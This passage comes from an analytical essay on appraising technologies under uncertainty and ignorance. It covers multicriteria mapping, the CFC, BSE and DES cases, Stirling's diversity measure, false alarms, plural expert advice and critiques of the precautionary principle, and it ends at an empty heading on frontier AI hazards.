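| Middle | A new carbon market; biochar, a charcoal that stores carbon in soil; capturing carbon dioxide from the air |
| Lowest | Spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere; business as usual |

The main exception was the specialists from industry, who put air capture first.

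Earlier appraisals had often favoured stratospheric particles. Many of those appraisals considered only geoengineering, so participants could not say that they preferred wind farms. This study included a wider range of options, which revealed that preference.

Citizens' and specialists' rankings were similar, but the rankings alone do not show that the two groups disagreed about whether the particles would work. Citizens gave the particles high scores for their ability to cool the planet, while specialists gave them low scores for effectiveness. Both groups gave them poor or very poor scores on environmental, social and ethical criteria. A trial that cooled the planet as intended might settle the disagreement about effectiveness, but it would not answer the ethical objections both groups shared, such as the lack of consent.

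The panels also had practical problems. Only two of the 12 specialists came to the joint workshop, so the citizens heard about the other ten perspectives from a researcher. The women's group scored the carbon market far lower than the men's group did, and Bellamy and colleagues think the women had probably misunderstood it. The women also tried to reach a consensus, which narrowed the range of their scores. A reader could easily mistake this for confidence about the options.

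### The influence of the researchers' options

Bellamy and colleagues wanted to broaden the debate, but none of the 14 options they offered (seven core and seven optional) was a way of adapting to climate change, such as building sea walls. Participants could add their own options, but this does not necessarily correct a gap in the original list. The additions that Bellamy and colleagues list from the citizens were all ways to cut emissions or remove carbon.

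The low score for stratospheric particles doesn't show what the citizens thought of research alone. The option meant focusing research and development on the particles, whereas the wind option meant building more turbines. Yet the citizens commented mostly on using the particles, and one asked what would happen if a country acted alone and another suffered. A person could reasonably oppose use but support research.

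The organisers also chose the order of discussion. *Crafting a public for geoengineering* describes how they let citizens talk about global environmental problems first, so that climate change and possible responses came up during the conversation. One interviewee contrasted this approach with a 2009 report by the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, which had assessed geoengineering as a technology in its own right. People naturally ask about alternatives if the discussion starts with climate change, and about how well the technology works if it starts with geoengineering. Researchers have to choose a starting point, but they could try both with different groups and see whether the rankings change.

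### Did the method improve decisions?

These studies give good evidence that multicriteria mapping can reveal why people disagree and uncover agreement between opponents. They don't show that it leads to better decisions, because none of the three main projects compared decisions made with and without a map.

PorGrow's participants were often positive about it. Almost everyone the researchers invited agreed to take part, and everyone who agreed completed the interview. A participant from a food company called it the most serious survey so far. Others complained about its length and complicated scoring, and some doubted that the results would influence policy. The participants' satisfaction is a good sign, but it doesn't show that the government learned anything from the interviews.

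Twelve interviews are enough to show that someone in the biotechnology industry sees merit in organic farming, but not to estimate how common that opinion is. A random sample of 12 will also miss a view held by one person in ten about 28% of the time (0.9¹²). Researchers can reduce this risk by choosing participants deliberately, but only for views they already know about. They could at least record how many new criteria each interview adds, and continue until the number is close to zero.

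The method also takes time. The oilseed rape study needed about six months of full-time work for 12 participants, or two weeks per participant. At two to three hours per interview, PorGrow's researchers spent roughly 380 to 570 hours on interviews alone. That much work is reasonable for a national policy on obesity or GM crops, but hard to justify for a routine product approval.

Gerber and colleagues nevertheless consider multicriteria mapping cheap compared with similar methods. They describe it alongside **social multicriteria evaluation**, in which participants agree on one set of options and criteria, researchers estimate the effects, and software usually ranks the options. A study of water supply on Spain's Costa del Sol used this method to compare eight policies on 11 criteria. Policies that reduced water demand did best. When participants reviewed the results, they suggested new options,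 which the researchers assessed in the same way.

Social multicriteria evaluation uses a shared set of estimates, which could prevent misunderstandings like the one about the carbon market. But the participants in the oilseed rape study disagreed most about which criteria to use and what the criteria meant, and this method would have required them to agree on both first.

Gerber and colleagues illustrate both methods with the same imaginary road through a wilderness but don't test them on the same real problem. In a fair trial, researchers would assign similar groups of people at random to one method or the other. They could then compare the cost, the number of useful options each group added and how well officials who read the results could explain the disagreement. Repeating the scoring a month later would also be useful, because a detailed map is of little use if people's answers change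 for no reason they can give.

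## Preparing for outcomes nobody has foreseen

Participants in a mapping interview can score only effects that somebody has thought of, and computer simulations of thousands of futures have the same limit. To show that unimagined harms matter, Stirling cites the cases of CFCs and the ozone layer, BSE, and chemicals that disrupt hormones. In 2016 Stirling wrote that the mechanisms and outcomes themselves were unexpected in all three, but in 2010 he had written that dissenting voices gave early warnings of the ozone and BSE harms. Both descriptions can be right if they refer to different years. Officials can investigate a warning once they receive it, but until then they must prepare in some other way.

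### Unimagined or ignored?

Manufacturers introduced CFCs in the 1930s to replace chemicals that were more hazardous in ordinary use. Richard Benedick, who led the American team in the later treaty talks, writes that for decades no one suspected CFCs of any harm. By 1971 people were worried about the ozone layer, but because of supersonic aircraft rather than CFCs, according to *Ozone and CFC’s*, a set of University of Leicester lecture notes. *The Discovery of Global Warming* describes how the scientist James Lovelock measured CFCs far out at sea and remarked in 1973 that they posed "no conceivable hazard".

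The chemists Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina published the first warning of ozone damage in June 1974. The European Environment Agency's *Conclusions* to its 2001 study therefore treat the damage as a case of ignorance only before 1974. After that, the harm was a known possibility that many people resisted. According to the New Statesman (2012), colleagues shunned Rowland for supporting a ban, and almost no university chemistry department invited him to speak for nearly a decade.

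BSE is a weaker example of ignorance than its place in Stirling's 2003 grid suggests. *The Bovine Spongiform Encephalopathy (BSE) Epidemic in the United Kingdom* (Cleeland, 2018) counts 170,000 infected cattle, 4.4 million more killed as a precaution, and 164 human deaths in Britain. The government acknowledged the first cattle cases in November 1986. *‘Mad cow disease’ 1980s–2000* (van Zwanenberg and Millstone) shows that senior officials realised at once that people might catch the disease, although they thought the chance acceptably small. Because officials had foreseen the human disease, it belonged under uncertainty from then on.

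The officials kept this largely to themselves. England's chief medical officer heard about BSE only in March 1988, when the agriculture ministry wanted support for leaving visibly sick cattle in the food supply. In May 1990 the government's advisers said that nobody could rule out a risk to people. The next month the agriculture minister told Parliament there was "clear scientific evidence that British beef is perfectly safe".

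In 1979, seven years before BSE was identified, a royal commission warned that turning slaughterhouse waste into animal feed could spread disease, and recommended minimum processing standards. A new government dropped the proposed rules. The warning covered the route by which BSE later spread, but nobody had predicted the disease itself, and it is still unclear whether the rules would have prevented it.

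Hormone-disrupting chemicals have a more mixed history. From the 1940s doctors gave pregnant women diethylstilboestrol (DES), a synthetic oestrogen, to prevent miscarriage. In 1971 American doctors linked it to a rare vaginal cancer in the women's daughters. The European Environment Agency calls the effect on the next generation a complete surprise. It also says nobody had foreseen that tributyltin, a chemical in ship paint, would build up in top predators. For many other suspected hormone disruptors, scientists still disagree about the harm.

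| Harm | First specific warning | Who gave it | Main response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone loss from CFCs | 1974 | Two university chemists | American ban on CFC aerosols in 1978; Montreal Protocol in 1987 |
| BSE in people | 1986 | The ministry's own vets | Sick cattle removed from food in 1988; ban on brains and other offal in 1989 |
| Cancer in the daughters of women who took DES | 1971 | Hospital doctors | American warning against use in pregnancy in 1971 |

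DES fits Stirling's argument best, because officials acted soon after somebody identified the harm. Ignorance about the harm from CFCs lasted about four decades, and the treaty came 13 years after the first warning. With BSE, much of the avoidable human exposure came after officials had seen the danger. An estimated 30,000 infected cattle, all at least halfway through the average incubation period, entered the food supply between mid-1988 and the end of 1989.

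### Finding out sooner

The European Environment Agency separates "institutional" ignorance, where somebody has the relevant information but the decision-makers don't, from "societal" ignorance, where nobody has it. The chief medical officer's ignorance of BSE was institutional, since people who knew about the disease could easily have passed the information on. Ignorance of the harm CFCs would do to the ozone layer was societal when they were invented, so nobody could have warned the inventors.

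Societal ignorance requires research and monitoring that don't depend on someone already suspecting a harm. British scientists discovered the ozone hole in 1985 while doing research for another purpose. With BSE, the ministry didn't look even where it had a suspicion. It assumed that cows did not pass the disease to their calves, began research on the question only in 1989, and eventually learned that they did. Nobody surveyed how many infected but healthy-looking cattle people were eating. The government kept citing the lack of evidence of harm, which meant little because nobody was collecting any.

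Monitoring also detects harm only after a delay. Suppose sales of a product grow by 10% a year and its harm takes 15 years to appear. When doctors see the first cases, people will be using about four times as much of it (1.1¹⁵ ≈ 4.2) as when those patients used it. Even if the government bans the product that day, most of the cases will appear after the ban.

Another approach is to search deliberately for blind spots. According to the European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?*, a chapter in a 2013 sequel to the original study, the European Union spent €28.5 billion over two decades on research in nanotechnology, biotechnology and information technology. About 3% of this, some €850 million, went on research into possible hazards. Nobody knows what the right share would be. Who chooses the questions matters at least as much as how much is spent, since a team developing a product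 has little reason to look for effects outside its own field. Stirling recommends drawing on people outside the usual disciplines, and gives the example of birdwatchers who had learned about changes in fish stocks.

Renn and colleagues screened chemicals by persistence and range, which are proxies for harm. The European Environment Agency adds novelty as a third warning sign, and argues that people could have spotted all three from the outset in CFCs, PCBs (a group of industrial chemicals) and MTBE (a petrol additive).

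Short-term poisoning is a less reliable proxy for slower harm. The immediate effects of asbestos, benzene and PCBs were obvious long before anyone recognised the slower ones, but CFCs and BSE had no such early effects.

Checking whether DES worked might have stopped doctors from prescribing it, whereas a filter for persistence and range would not have, because the women took it on purpose. A controlled trial in 1953 found that DES did not prevent miscarriages, yet doctors went on prescribing it. If a drug does no good, even a small chance of an unknown harm is reason enough to stop using it. Checking for benefits is especially useful under ignorance because nobody has to guess what the harm might be.

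### Collingridge's dilemma

People will miss some of a technology's effects until it is in wide use, however hard they look. David Collingridge, a British writer on technology policy, described the resulting dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A new technology is easy to change, but people don't yet know its effects. By the time they do, so much investment, law and habit depend on it that changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge advised people to prefer choices whose mistakes they could detect quickly and correct cheaply.

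Stirling also recommends asking how reversible a technology's effects are and how flexible the commitments behind it are. The two can differ, as they did with CFCs. Industry was flexible enough to phase out almost all production, but CFCs last so long in the atmosphere that Benedick expected their damage to continue for decades after emissions stopped.

A country can compare how reversible its options are without knowing what harm they might do. Suppose it is choosing between two new refrigerants. One would save £10 million more but stays in the air for 50 years, while the other breaks down after one. If either turned out to do £1 million of damage a year, the damage still to come after a ban would be £50 million for the long-lasting refrigerant and £1 million for the other. Assuming both are equally likely to do this damage, the extra saving justifies choosing the long-lasting one only if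 that chance is below about 20% (10 ÷ 49). With damage of £5 million a year, the limit falls to about 4%. The country can use these limits as the pesticide regulator uses its thresholds.

Flexibility is hard to keep because the commitments that reduce it also make a technology cheaper and more useful. Stirling gives the QWERTY keyboard and the light-water reactor as examples of designs that crowded out alternatives. A government can keep some flexibility by licensing a product for five years instead of indefinitely, or by allowing it in one region first. But a firm that may lose its licence in five years will invest less, so the public may lose some of the benefit even if nothing goes wrong.

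### Measuring diversity

Stirling's other protection against ignorance is to rely on several different options at once. His measure of diversity takes each pair of options, multiplies their shares by each other and by the difference between them, and adds up the results:

D = Σ pᵢpⱼdᵢⱼ

Here pᵢ and pⱼ are the shares of two options, and dᵢⱼ is the difference between them on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1. The sum counts each pair once.

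Suppose a country gets half its electricity from each of two sources. If both are nuclear reactors of similar design, and the difference between them is rated 0.1, the country's diversity is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.025. If one is nuclear power and the other is wind, with a difference of 0.9, its diversity is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.225, nine times as much. A country with 90% nuclear power and 10% wind scores only 0.081, because so small a share of wind would give it little protection.

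By a simple count of options, the two similar reactors would be as diverse as nuclear power and wind. Stirling's measure also makes it hard to look diverse by relabelling. Splitting the nuclear half equally between two designs with a difference of 0.1 raises the score only from 0.225 to about 0.231.

Oddly, the measure can rise when the country drops an option. Suppose two options have a difference of 1, and a third lies midway between them, with a difference of 0.5 from each. With equal shares of all three, diversity is about 0.22. If the country drops the middle option and splits its share equally between the others, diversity rises to 0.25. Someone who wants as many independent fallbacks as possible should therefore look at the list of options as well as the score.

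The differences are a matter of judgement too. Nuclear power and wind look very different to an engineer who compares fuels, but less so to one who notices that both depend on the same control software. The figure of 0.9 could be too high if both can fail because of a shared component that nobody has considered. Analysts can recalculate the score with different people's figures, but this won't account for a similarity that everyone has missed.

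Replacing a harmful product with a closely related one gives little protection. Many manufacturers replaced CFCs with HCFCs, which are chemically similar and also damage the ozone layer, though less. In a set of slides, Gee (2014) questions such "one molecule along" innovation and quotes Joe Farman, who helped discover the ozone hole, on the cost of phasing out HCFCs as well.

### What diversity costs

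Suppose each electricity source has an independent 10% chance of a hidden flaw that would force the country to shut it down. With a single source, the country has a 10% chance of losing all its power. With two equal sources, it has only a 1% chance of losing everything but an 18% chance of losing half. The average loss is the same, but diversity is still worthwhile because losing all the power would surely be more than twice as bad as losing half. If the two sources are similar reactors that share the flaw, however, the country may still lose everything.

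In 1970, a fungal blight destroyed about 15% of the American maize crop and revealed the danger of growing uniform crops. Most of the farmers' hybrid maize shared an inherited trait that made it vulnerable to the fungus.

Diversity usually costs money. If nuclear power cost £50 per megawatt-hour and wind £60, an even split would cost £5 more per megawatt-hour than nuclear power alone. A country that used 100 million megawatt-hours a year would pay an extra £500 million. This may be reasonable insurance, but the diversity score can't be used to decide whether it is, because the score is not in pounds and does not measure how bad a shutdown would be.

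For some technologies, diversity could increase the danger. Drawing electricity from several sources reduces risk because a flaw in one affects only that source's share. A gene drive could spread across a continent from a single release, so developing five gene drives would create five chances of a continent-wide mistake. Diversity is therefore a poor defence against harms that can spread by themselves, and reversibility matters more.

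### Unknown harms on every side

Ignorance can't be a reason to reject new technologies in general, because the alternatives might also have unknown effects. Refusing CFCs in the 1930s would have meant keeping refrigerants that were more dangerous in the home. Stirling accepts this and says precaution should apply equally to every option, including doing nothing.

Every option may bring surprises, so an official has to compare them on things such as how long people have used them, how widely their effects would spread and how easily they could be undone. Long use is some reassurance, though not much if nobody has been looking for harm. CFCs had been on the market for about 40 years when Rowland and Molina published their warning.

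### How common are false alarms?

Officials who act on early warnings will sometimes act against harms that don't exist. The European Environment Agency conceded in 2001 that too much precaution can deprive society of innovations and lines of research. Its first volume contained only cases in which people had acted too late. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, written for the 2013 volume, Hansen and Tickner therefore searched the literature and interviewed experts to find regulations that critics had called unnecessary. They found 88 alleged cases.

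They counted a case as a genuine false alarm only if regulators had acted against a suspected risk and later evidence gave at least 67% confidence that the risk did not exist. Their 88 cases divide as follows:

| Finding | Cases |
|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 |
| The evidence is still uncertain or disputed | 32 |
| People raised an alarm, but regulators did not act | 11 |
| Critics had considered only some of the risks | 7 |
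| Reducing one risk would have increased another | 6 |
| Genuine false alarm | 4 |

The four false alarms were all American: warning labels on the sweetener saccharin, reluctance to allow food irradiation, extra maize planting in 1971 in case the blight returned, and mass vaccination against swine flu in 1976. Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false alarms is no reason to avoid precaution where it is warranted.

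All three of Stirling's cases are among the 88 that critics called false alarms. Hansen and Tickner classed ozone loss as real, but put hormone disruptors and the human form of BSE under "the jury is still out". Their classification of the human form of BSE is strange, given the deaths and the evidence from 1996 onwards that BSE caused them.

In *Regulatory False Positives*, Cox (2007) criticized an earlier version of the review for making the opposite mistake and calling uncertain risks "real". For example, the researchers had counted an assumption that children swallow contaminated soil as evidence that the risk from dioxin was real. If Cox is right, some of the 28 risks classed as real belong in another row.

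Four out of 88, or about 5%, is therefore a minimum. If every disputed case eventually proved harmless and regulators had acted in all of them, the total would be 36, or 41%. Neither figure can be generalised to all precautionary regulations, because the list contains only cases that somebody had criticised and leaves out products that companies quietly abandoned because they expected a refusal. The list also does not show whether regulators spent too much on the risks that were real. The review is therefore only weak evidence that false alarms are rare, though it is good evidence that critics often dismiss risks as false alarms too soon.

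The swine flu case shows the harm that responding to a false alarm can do. After a new strain of flu infected soldiers at an army base in New Jersey, President Gerald Ford decided to vaccinate the whole population. About 40 million people received the vaccine, but the epidemic never came. By mid-December 1976 officials had reports of 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, including six deaths. The disease affected roughly one in 100,000 to 200,000 vaccinated people, compared with fewer than one in a million unvaccinated people. The programme and the lawsuits that followed cost more than $200 million.

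One adviser suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there were clearer signs of an epidemic. This would have kept the decision reversible, but the committee never properly discussed the idea. Some members thought distribution would take too long, because in 1957 a flu epidemic had arrived early and only about half the doses were ever used. Storing the vaccine would have prevented the side effects in 1976, but if the epidemic had come, the delay might have killed far more people than the vaccine did.

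## Reporting disagreement and deciding with precaution

Advice that contains only one recommendation can easily hide an option that deserved more discussion, such as storing the swine flu vaccine in 1976. In his 2010 article, Stirling instead proposes advice that sets out several reasonable interpretations of the evidence (plural) and links each one to the questions, assumptions and values behind it (conditional).

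To write it, an adviser states each reasonable conclusion, what it assumes, who holds it and what evidence would change it. A report on the pesticide, using the earlier figures without the moderate scenario, might contain this table:

| Conclusion | Main assumptions | Who holds it | What would change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | Severe harm is 5% likely | Manufacturer | Evidence that severe harm is more than 20% likely |
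| Approve with limits | Severe harm is 30% likely, and farmers keep to the limits | Farmer | Evidence that farmers often spray near rivers |
| Refuse | Severe harm is 30% likely, and its losses are four times as bad as the regulator's figures | Angler | Evidence that severe harm is less than 27% likely |

The last column is the most useful for the regulator. If a new study put the chance of severe harm at 25% and everyone accepted it, all three parties would choose limits, although the farmer and the angler would still disagree about how much the river matters. But if a study of spraying showed that farmers ignore the limits, the farmer would move to full approval while the angler would still want refusal.

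### The Bank of England and the GM crop review

Stirling's main example of good practice is the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee, whose nine members set Britain's main interest rate. In November 2025 they voted 5–4 to hold the rate at 4% instead of cutting it to 3.75%. Each member explains their vote in a separate paragraph of the minutes, *Bank Rate maintained at 4%* (Bank of England, 2025).

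All nine had the same data and the same two alternative scenarios, persistent inflation and weak demand. Catherine Mann expected inflation to persist, and thought that even the weak-demand scenario supported holding the rate. Alan Taylor rejected the Bank's central forecast as too optimistic about the economy and voted for a cut. The governor, Andrew Bailey, thought weak demand was the more likely danger, but wanted more than one month of good inflation figures before cutting. Because the vote was 5–4, readers of Bailey's paragraph could tell which evidence might change the decision.

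In the opening remarks of *Monetary Policy Press Conference*, Bailey (2025) presented the individual paragraphs as part of the Bank's response to the Bernanke Review, an outside review of its forecasting. Members were still giving separate reasons in 2026, when they voted 7–2 to hold the rate at 3.75%, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald.

Interest rates are a fairly easy case, though. The committee has a fixed target of 2% inflation, so its members don't argue about the goal. They can also change the rate at their next meeting, six weeks later, although one member, Clare Lombardelli, warned that a reversal would damage their credibility. The minutes are a good model for reporting uncertainty, but they don't show that the format works when people disagree about what counts as harm.

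The British government's 2003 science review of GM crops was a harder test. Its panel included Stirling, a conservation official, several university scientists, and members from the biotechnology companies Monsanto and Syngenta (Foundation for Science and Technology, 2003). The panel reported gaps in knowledge and differing views, and gave "neither a red nor a green light" to the technology. Stirling thinks this helped supporters and critics of GM crops work together, because neither side had to defeat the other.

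The panel's open format evidently didn't remove conflict. Times Higher Education reported that Carlo Leifert, a specialist in organic agriculture, had resigned from the panel a month before publication because he thought the review was ignoring too many issues and suggesting that there was nothing to worry about. Stirling also says that the panel's minutes record covert attempts to damage his own career.

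Some readers still looked for a verdict. *Many shades of grey in public picture of GM* (2003), a leading article in Times Higher Education, called the report "the definitive document" and said that it had answered yes to one question, whether GM food was safe. That reading may be fair, because plural advice can answer one question firmly and leave others open, provided that readers can tell which questions it has settled.

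Stirling had met more resistance when he tried to interest the government in his earlier mapping of GM crops. Several civil servants told him that results in this form would be "absolutely no use" in making policy. When he finally presented them to Mo Mowlam, the cabinet minister responsible, she welcomed the chance to see different perspectives on a range of options. He concluded that the obstacle was the people around the minister. This is Stirling's recollection of one meeting, and Mowlam's welcome doesn't show that she used the results. Still, it suggests that officials should ask ministers what kind of advice they want before simplifying it.

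### Objections to plural advice

Advisers can report disagreement and still provide the single answer that critics often say a decision needs. The Bank's committee, for example, publishes one interest rate and nine explanations. Stirling adds that advisers might even work faster this way.

In an emergency, the public may need one clear instruction. Shaw and Scully (2023), in *The foundations of influencing policy and practice*, recall the 2017 Grenfell Tower fire in London, which killed 72 people. The standard advice in a high-rise fire was to stay in one's flat, and managers took almost two hours to change it to "evacuate". Residents could not have used a list of expert opinions, but the people instructing them needed to know that the advice assumed the fire would not spread between flats, and what signs should lead them to abandon it.

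A minister who receives several conclusions may also pick the most convenient one, but single-verdict advice doesn't prevent this. Shaw and Scully argue that during the Covid-19 pandemic British ministers claimed to "follow the science", as though it were a single truth, while selecting the findings that justified their policies. According to The Independent, the UK Covid-19 Inquiry found that ministers had not received a broad enough range of scientific opinion before the pandemic, and that their advisers had lacked the freedom to dissent. The inquiry's *Module 1 Report* recommends bringing in outside experts to challenge orthodoxy. These findings support telling ministers about dissent, though they can't show that plural advice would have produced better plans.

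Industries that profit from doubt are a more serious problem, because they can quote any published disagreement as a reason to delay regulation. Stirling replies that plural advice can still be manipulated but makes political pressure easier to see. Seeing the pressure helps only if readers discount critics with a vested interest, and experiments in *The impacts of expertise, conflict, and scientific literacy on trust and belief* (van Antwerpen, Green and colleagues, 2025) suggest that many don't.

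The study's participants were 105 students, 110 people from an international online panel and 105 Australians. Each read 16 short news articles in which one scientist made a claim and another person called it debatable. The researchers varied whether the critic worked in the relevant field and whether the critic had a vested interest, such as a job with a producer of weight-loss pills. In all three groups, people trusted the original scientist 0.5 to 0.7 points less, on a scale from 0 to 10, when the critic had relevant expertise. A vested interest weakened the critic's effect only among the students. The Australians trusted critics with vested interests less (3.96 points against 4.95), but this made no clear difference to their trust in the original scientist.

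Advisers should therefore report a dissenter's evidence as well as their employer, and ask the dissenter what result would change their mind. Somebody who only wants delay will find it hard to name one. Readers may respond better to such a report than to these articles, which were about 50 words long and never explained why the critic disagreed.

Listing views side by side can also make a weak one look respectable. Stirling would include only reasonable interpretations, but somebody has to decide what is reasonable. Advisers could exclude any view that depends on a factual claim the evidence has refuted, but they should not exclude an unusual value judgement just because few people share it. For factual disputes, they should state how much evidence each side has. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes a study of news stories in which mentioning disagreement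 among experts made people less sure about climate science, while adding context made them more sure. The number of experts on each side is also useful context, but it depends on who chose the experts.

### How readers respond

Readers often react badly to disagreement between experts. *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* (Gretton and Mastroianni, 2025), a review by two Canadian government researchers, compares this reaction with responses to other kinds of uncertainty. In one experiment, people who read conflicting claims about whether red meat causes cancer trusted scientists less than did people who read consistent claims. Numerical ranges usually did little harm, while a vague statement that "there is some uncertainty" could reduce trust. If experts disagree only about a probability, it is probably better to report a range such as "20% to 30%" than to say that they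 disagree.

Admitting uncertainty from the start can protect trust if a claim later turns out to be wrong. In a study of Covid-19 vaccines, people learned that a vaccine was less effective than a government representative had said, and their trust fell less if the original message had mentioned uncertainty. Another study found that greater agreement among experts increased support for a policy among people who trusted scientists but reduced it among people who distrusted them, perhaps because they suspected collusion.

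Evidence on whether precautions increase public trust is mixed. In a Canadian experiment, people were told that experts disagreed about the danger of a fictitious micro-organism in tap water, and they trusted the government slightly more when it recommended precautions. But Wiedemann and Schütz (2005) found in *The Precautionary Principle and Risk Perception* that precautions against radiation from mobile phones and their masts could increase people's concern and reduce their trust in public health protection.

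EFSA's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* describes a small focus group in which statements of uncertainty did not change most participants' confidence in the agency. Technical policy-makers disagreed about the format. Some wanted details of every source of uncertainty, while others wanted only the general direction of the uncertainty. A short summary with the details behind it would suit both.

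Most of this research measures whether people trust a source, so it can't show whether a minister decides better after reading about a disagreement. Some loss of trust may be reasonable, because a reader who becomes less certain when experts disagree has understood them correctly.

### The precautionary principle

A regulator who has read several conclusions still has to choose what to do. The best-known guide to choosing without firm evidence is the precautionary principle, which grew out of German environmental policy and entered many international agreements. The most widely accepted version is Principle 15 of the 1992 Rio Declaration. Under it, when there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage", governments may not use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason for "postponing cost-effective measures to prevent environmental degradation". They must still decide which measure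 to take.

In 2016 Stirling described precaution as a duty to appraise the options more widely. Officials should consider all the alternatives and examine the claimed benefits as closely as the harms. They should also follow a product through its whole life, including disposal. PCBs, for example, escaped when people scrapped old electrical equipment. After this appraisal, officials might ban a product or instead require labels, monitoring, tighter standards or compensation for victims, an approach Stirling calls "steering, not stopping" innovation.

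Renn's (2003) *Review of “The Precautionary Approach to Risk Appraisal”* supports this reading. Renn says that precaution requires different kinds of science, not less, and that Stirling's recommendations make the procedure predictable even if they don't determine the result. But in Renn's summary, Stirling also wanted officials to worry more about mistaken approvals than about undue restrictions. This is hard to reconcile with Stirling's later claim that precaution treats every option alike. If officials wrongly refuse a gene drive that would have stopped malaria, that restriction could cause more deaths than a mistaken approval.

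The philosopher Steve Clarke asks what moderate versions of the precautionary principle add to cost-benefit analysis. *Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis of experiments on dangerous pathogens, explains that a good cost-benefit analysis should already include plausible and serious harms. The principle may therefore add little in theory, but in practice a duty to look further would have improved many of the energy studies. Stirling admits that looking further takes more money, time and attention.

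### Does precaution forbid everything?

*Logical fallacies persist in invasion biology* quotes the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who calls the precautionary principle "literally incoherent" and "paralyzing". There are risks on all sides, so in his view the principle forbids "action, inaction, and everything in between". Releasing a gene drive, for example, might do lasting damage to an ecosystem, while keeping it in the laboratory might leave many people to die of malaria.

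Whether Sunstein is right depends on the version of the precautionary principle. *The Harms of Enhancement and the Conclusive Reasons View* distinguishes a weak version, that uncertainty is no reason to ignore a risk, from one that puts the burden of proof on people who propose a risky activity, and from a strong version that rules out any policy with a serious risk, whatever its expected benefits. Sunstein's argument works against the strong version, because anyone who applied it consistently would have to reject both releasing the gene drive and withholding it. They could avoid this by applying it only to new technologies, but then they would be ignoring the malaria deaths. The Rio wording and Stirling's duty to appraise don't have this problem, since neither rules out every risky option.

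### Peterson's proof

In 2006 the philosopher Martin Peterson argued more formally against precaution as a rule for choosing between options. One version of the rule he considered requires a decision-maker to prefer the option less likely to cause a catastrophe, and to treat two options as equally good if they are equally likely to cause one.

Suppose two reactor designs each have a 3% chance of a fatal accident. The first has a 2% chance of killing 10 people and a 1% chance of killing 1,000. The second has a 1% chance of killing 10 and a 2% chance of killing 1,000. The rule treats them as equally good, but any sensible person would choose the first because it is less likely to kill 1,000 people. Supporters of precaution can avoid this contradiction by dropping the part of the rule about ties and comparing how bad the accidents would be.

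Peterson also considered a much weaker rule. If two options might lead to equally bad catastrophes, and neither chance is negligible, the decision-maker should reject the option that is "sufficiently more likely" to lead to one. He proved that this rule conflicts with three other requirements taken together:

- The decision-maker can rank all the options consistently.
- The decision-maker never prefers one option to another that does at least as well in every possible case.
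- Some reduction in the chance of a catastrophe can exactly make up for worse odds among the ordinary outcomes.

The last requirement causes most of the trouble. Suppose a patient regards death as the only catastrophe and has to choose between two treatments:

| Treatment | Cured | Still ill | Dead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 10% | 89% | 1% |
| Bold | 90% | 8% | 2% |

If doubling the chance of death makes it sufficiently more likely, the rule requires the cautious treatment, however good the bold treatment's odds of a cure. A patient willing to trade some safety for a much better chance of recovery would choose the bold treatment, and so can't accept the rule.

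In *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, Boyer-Kassem (2017) replies that Peterson's premises are open to doubt. People who favour precaution often think no ordinary benefit can make up for a catastrophe, so they have no reason to accept the requirement about trade-offs. Peterson's theorem also needs a list of possible outcomes, whereas Stirling and David Gee think precaution matters most when the list is incomplete.

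Boyer-Kassem also objects that Peterson's weaker rule compares options only by the most likely catastrophe for each. Suppose a team can repair a leaking nuclear plant in two ways. One has a 6% chance of killing them in a single kind of accident. The other could kill them in ten kinds of accident, each about 2% likely, for a total of about 20%. Under the rule, the team would compare 6% with 2% and choose the second repair, even though it is more likely to kill them.

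### Stewart's extension

Stewart (2024), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, answers several of these objections by proving similar results from weaker assumptions. People only have to identify the options they find acceptable. They need not be able to say which of two events is more likely or which of two options is better. Stewart also drops the requirement about exact trade-offs and assumes only that, in at least one pair of options with the same possible outcomes, the one sufficiently more likely to end in catastrophe is still acceptable.

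The proof then needs only one counterexample, because under the precautionary rule the more dangerous option in such a pair is never acceptable. A patient who would accept the bold treatment provides one. Supporters of the rule must therefore refuse every trade of this kind, however large the benefit, and they can't avoid this by appealing to unknown probabilities or incomparable values.

Stewart's version also avoids the problem with the leaking plant, because it combines all the ways of reaching the same catastrophe and so compares 6% with 20%. It still needs a list of outcomes. The list can be vague and provisional, but Stewart doubts that precaution has any interesting use without one. That doubt seems right for a rule that compares the chances of catastrophes, but it doesn't apply to monitoring for surprises or choosing reversible technologies, which need no list.

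| Version of precaution | Does Sunstein's charge apply? | Do Peterson's and Stewart's arguments apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty is no excuse for delay (Rio) | No | No |
| Proponents must show that an activity is safe | Only if people who want to keep things as they are must do the same | Only if officials also use it to rank options |
| Reject every option with a serious risk | Yes, if all the options have one | Yes, for anyone who would accept even one trade-off |
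| Reject the option more likely to cause a catastrophe | No, because another option remains | Yes, for anyone who would accept even one trade-off |
| Appraise all the options more widely (Stirling) | No | No |

These arguments don't apply to Stirling's version of precaution, partly because it requires less of officials. Officials can carry out the wider appraisal he wants and still not know which option to choose.

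Stewart discusses a two-step rule that could help decision-makers. The decision-maker first keeps every option that has the highest expected benefit under at least one credible probability. They then choose the one that does best under its own least favourable probability. Suppose experts put the chance of severe harm from the pesticide between 10% and 30%, a range that earlier left the regulator undecided between approval and limits. Refusal is never the best option within this range, so the regulator rules it out. At 30%, the expected benefit is 10 for approval and 30 for limits, so the regulator should choose limits.

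Bartha and DesRoches, whose work Stewart cites, say people should avoid catastrophe first and then compare expected benefits. If the regulator regards severe harm as a catastrophe, this order leads it to refuse.

Stewart's rule is also harder to apply when people disagree about values. Suppose the regulator accepts the angler's loss figures as reasonable too, and on the same scale as the farmer's. Refusal now passes the first step, because on the angler's figures it is the best option if severe harm is more than 27% likely. It also wins the second step, because its worst expected benefit is 0, while that of limits is now −6. Before using the rule, the regulator has to decide whether to count the angler's figures, and it should publish the results with and without them.

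## Where the hazards of frontier AI fall

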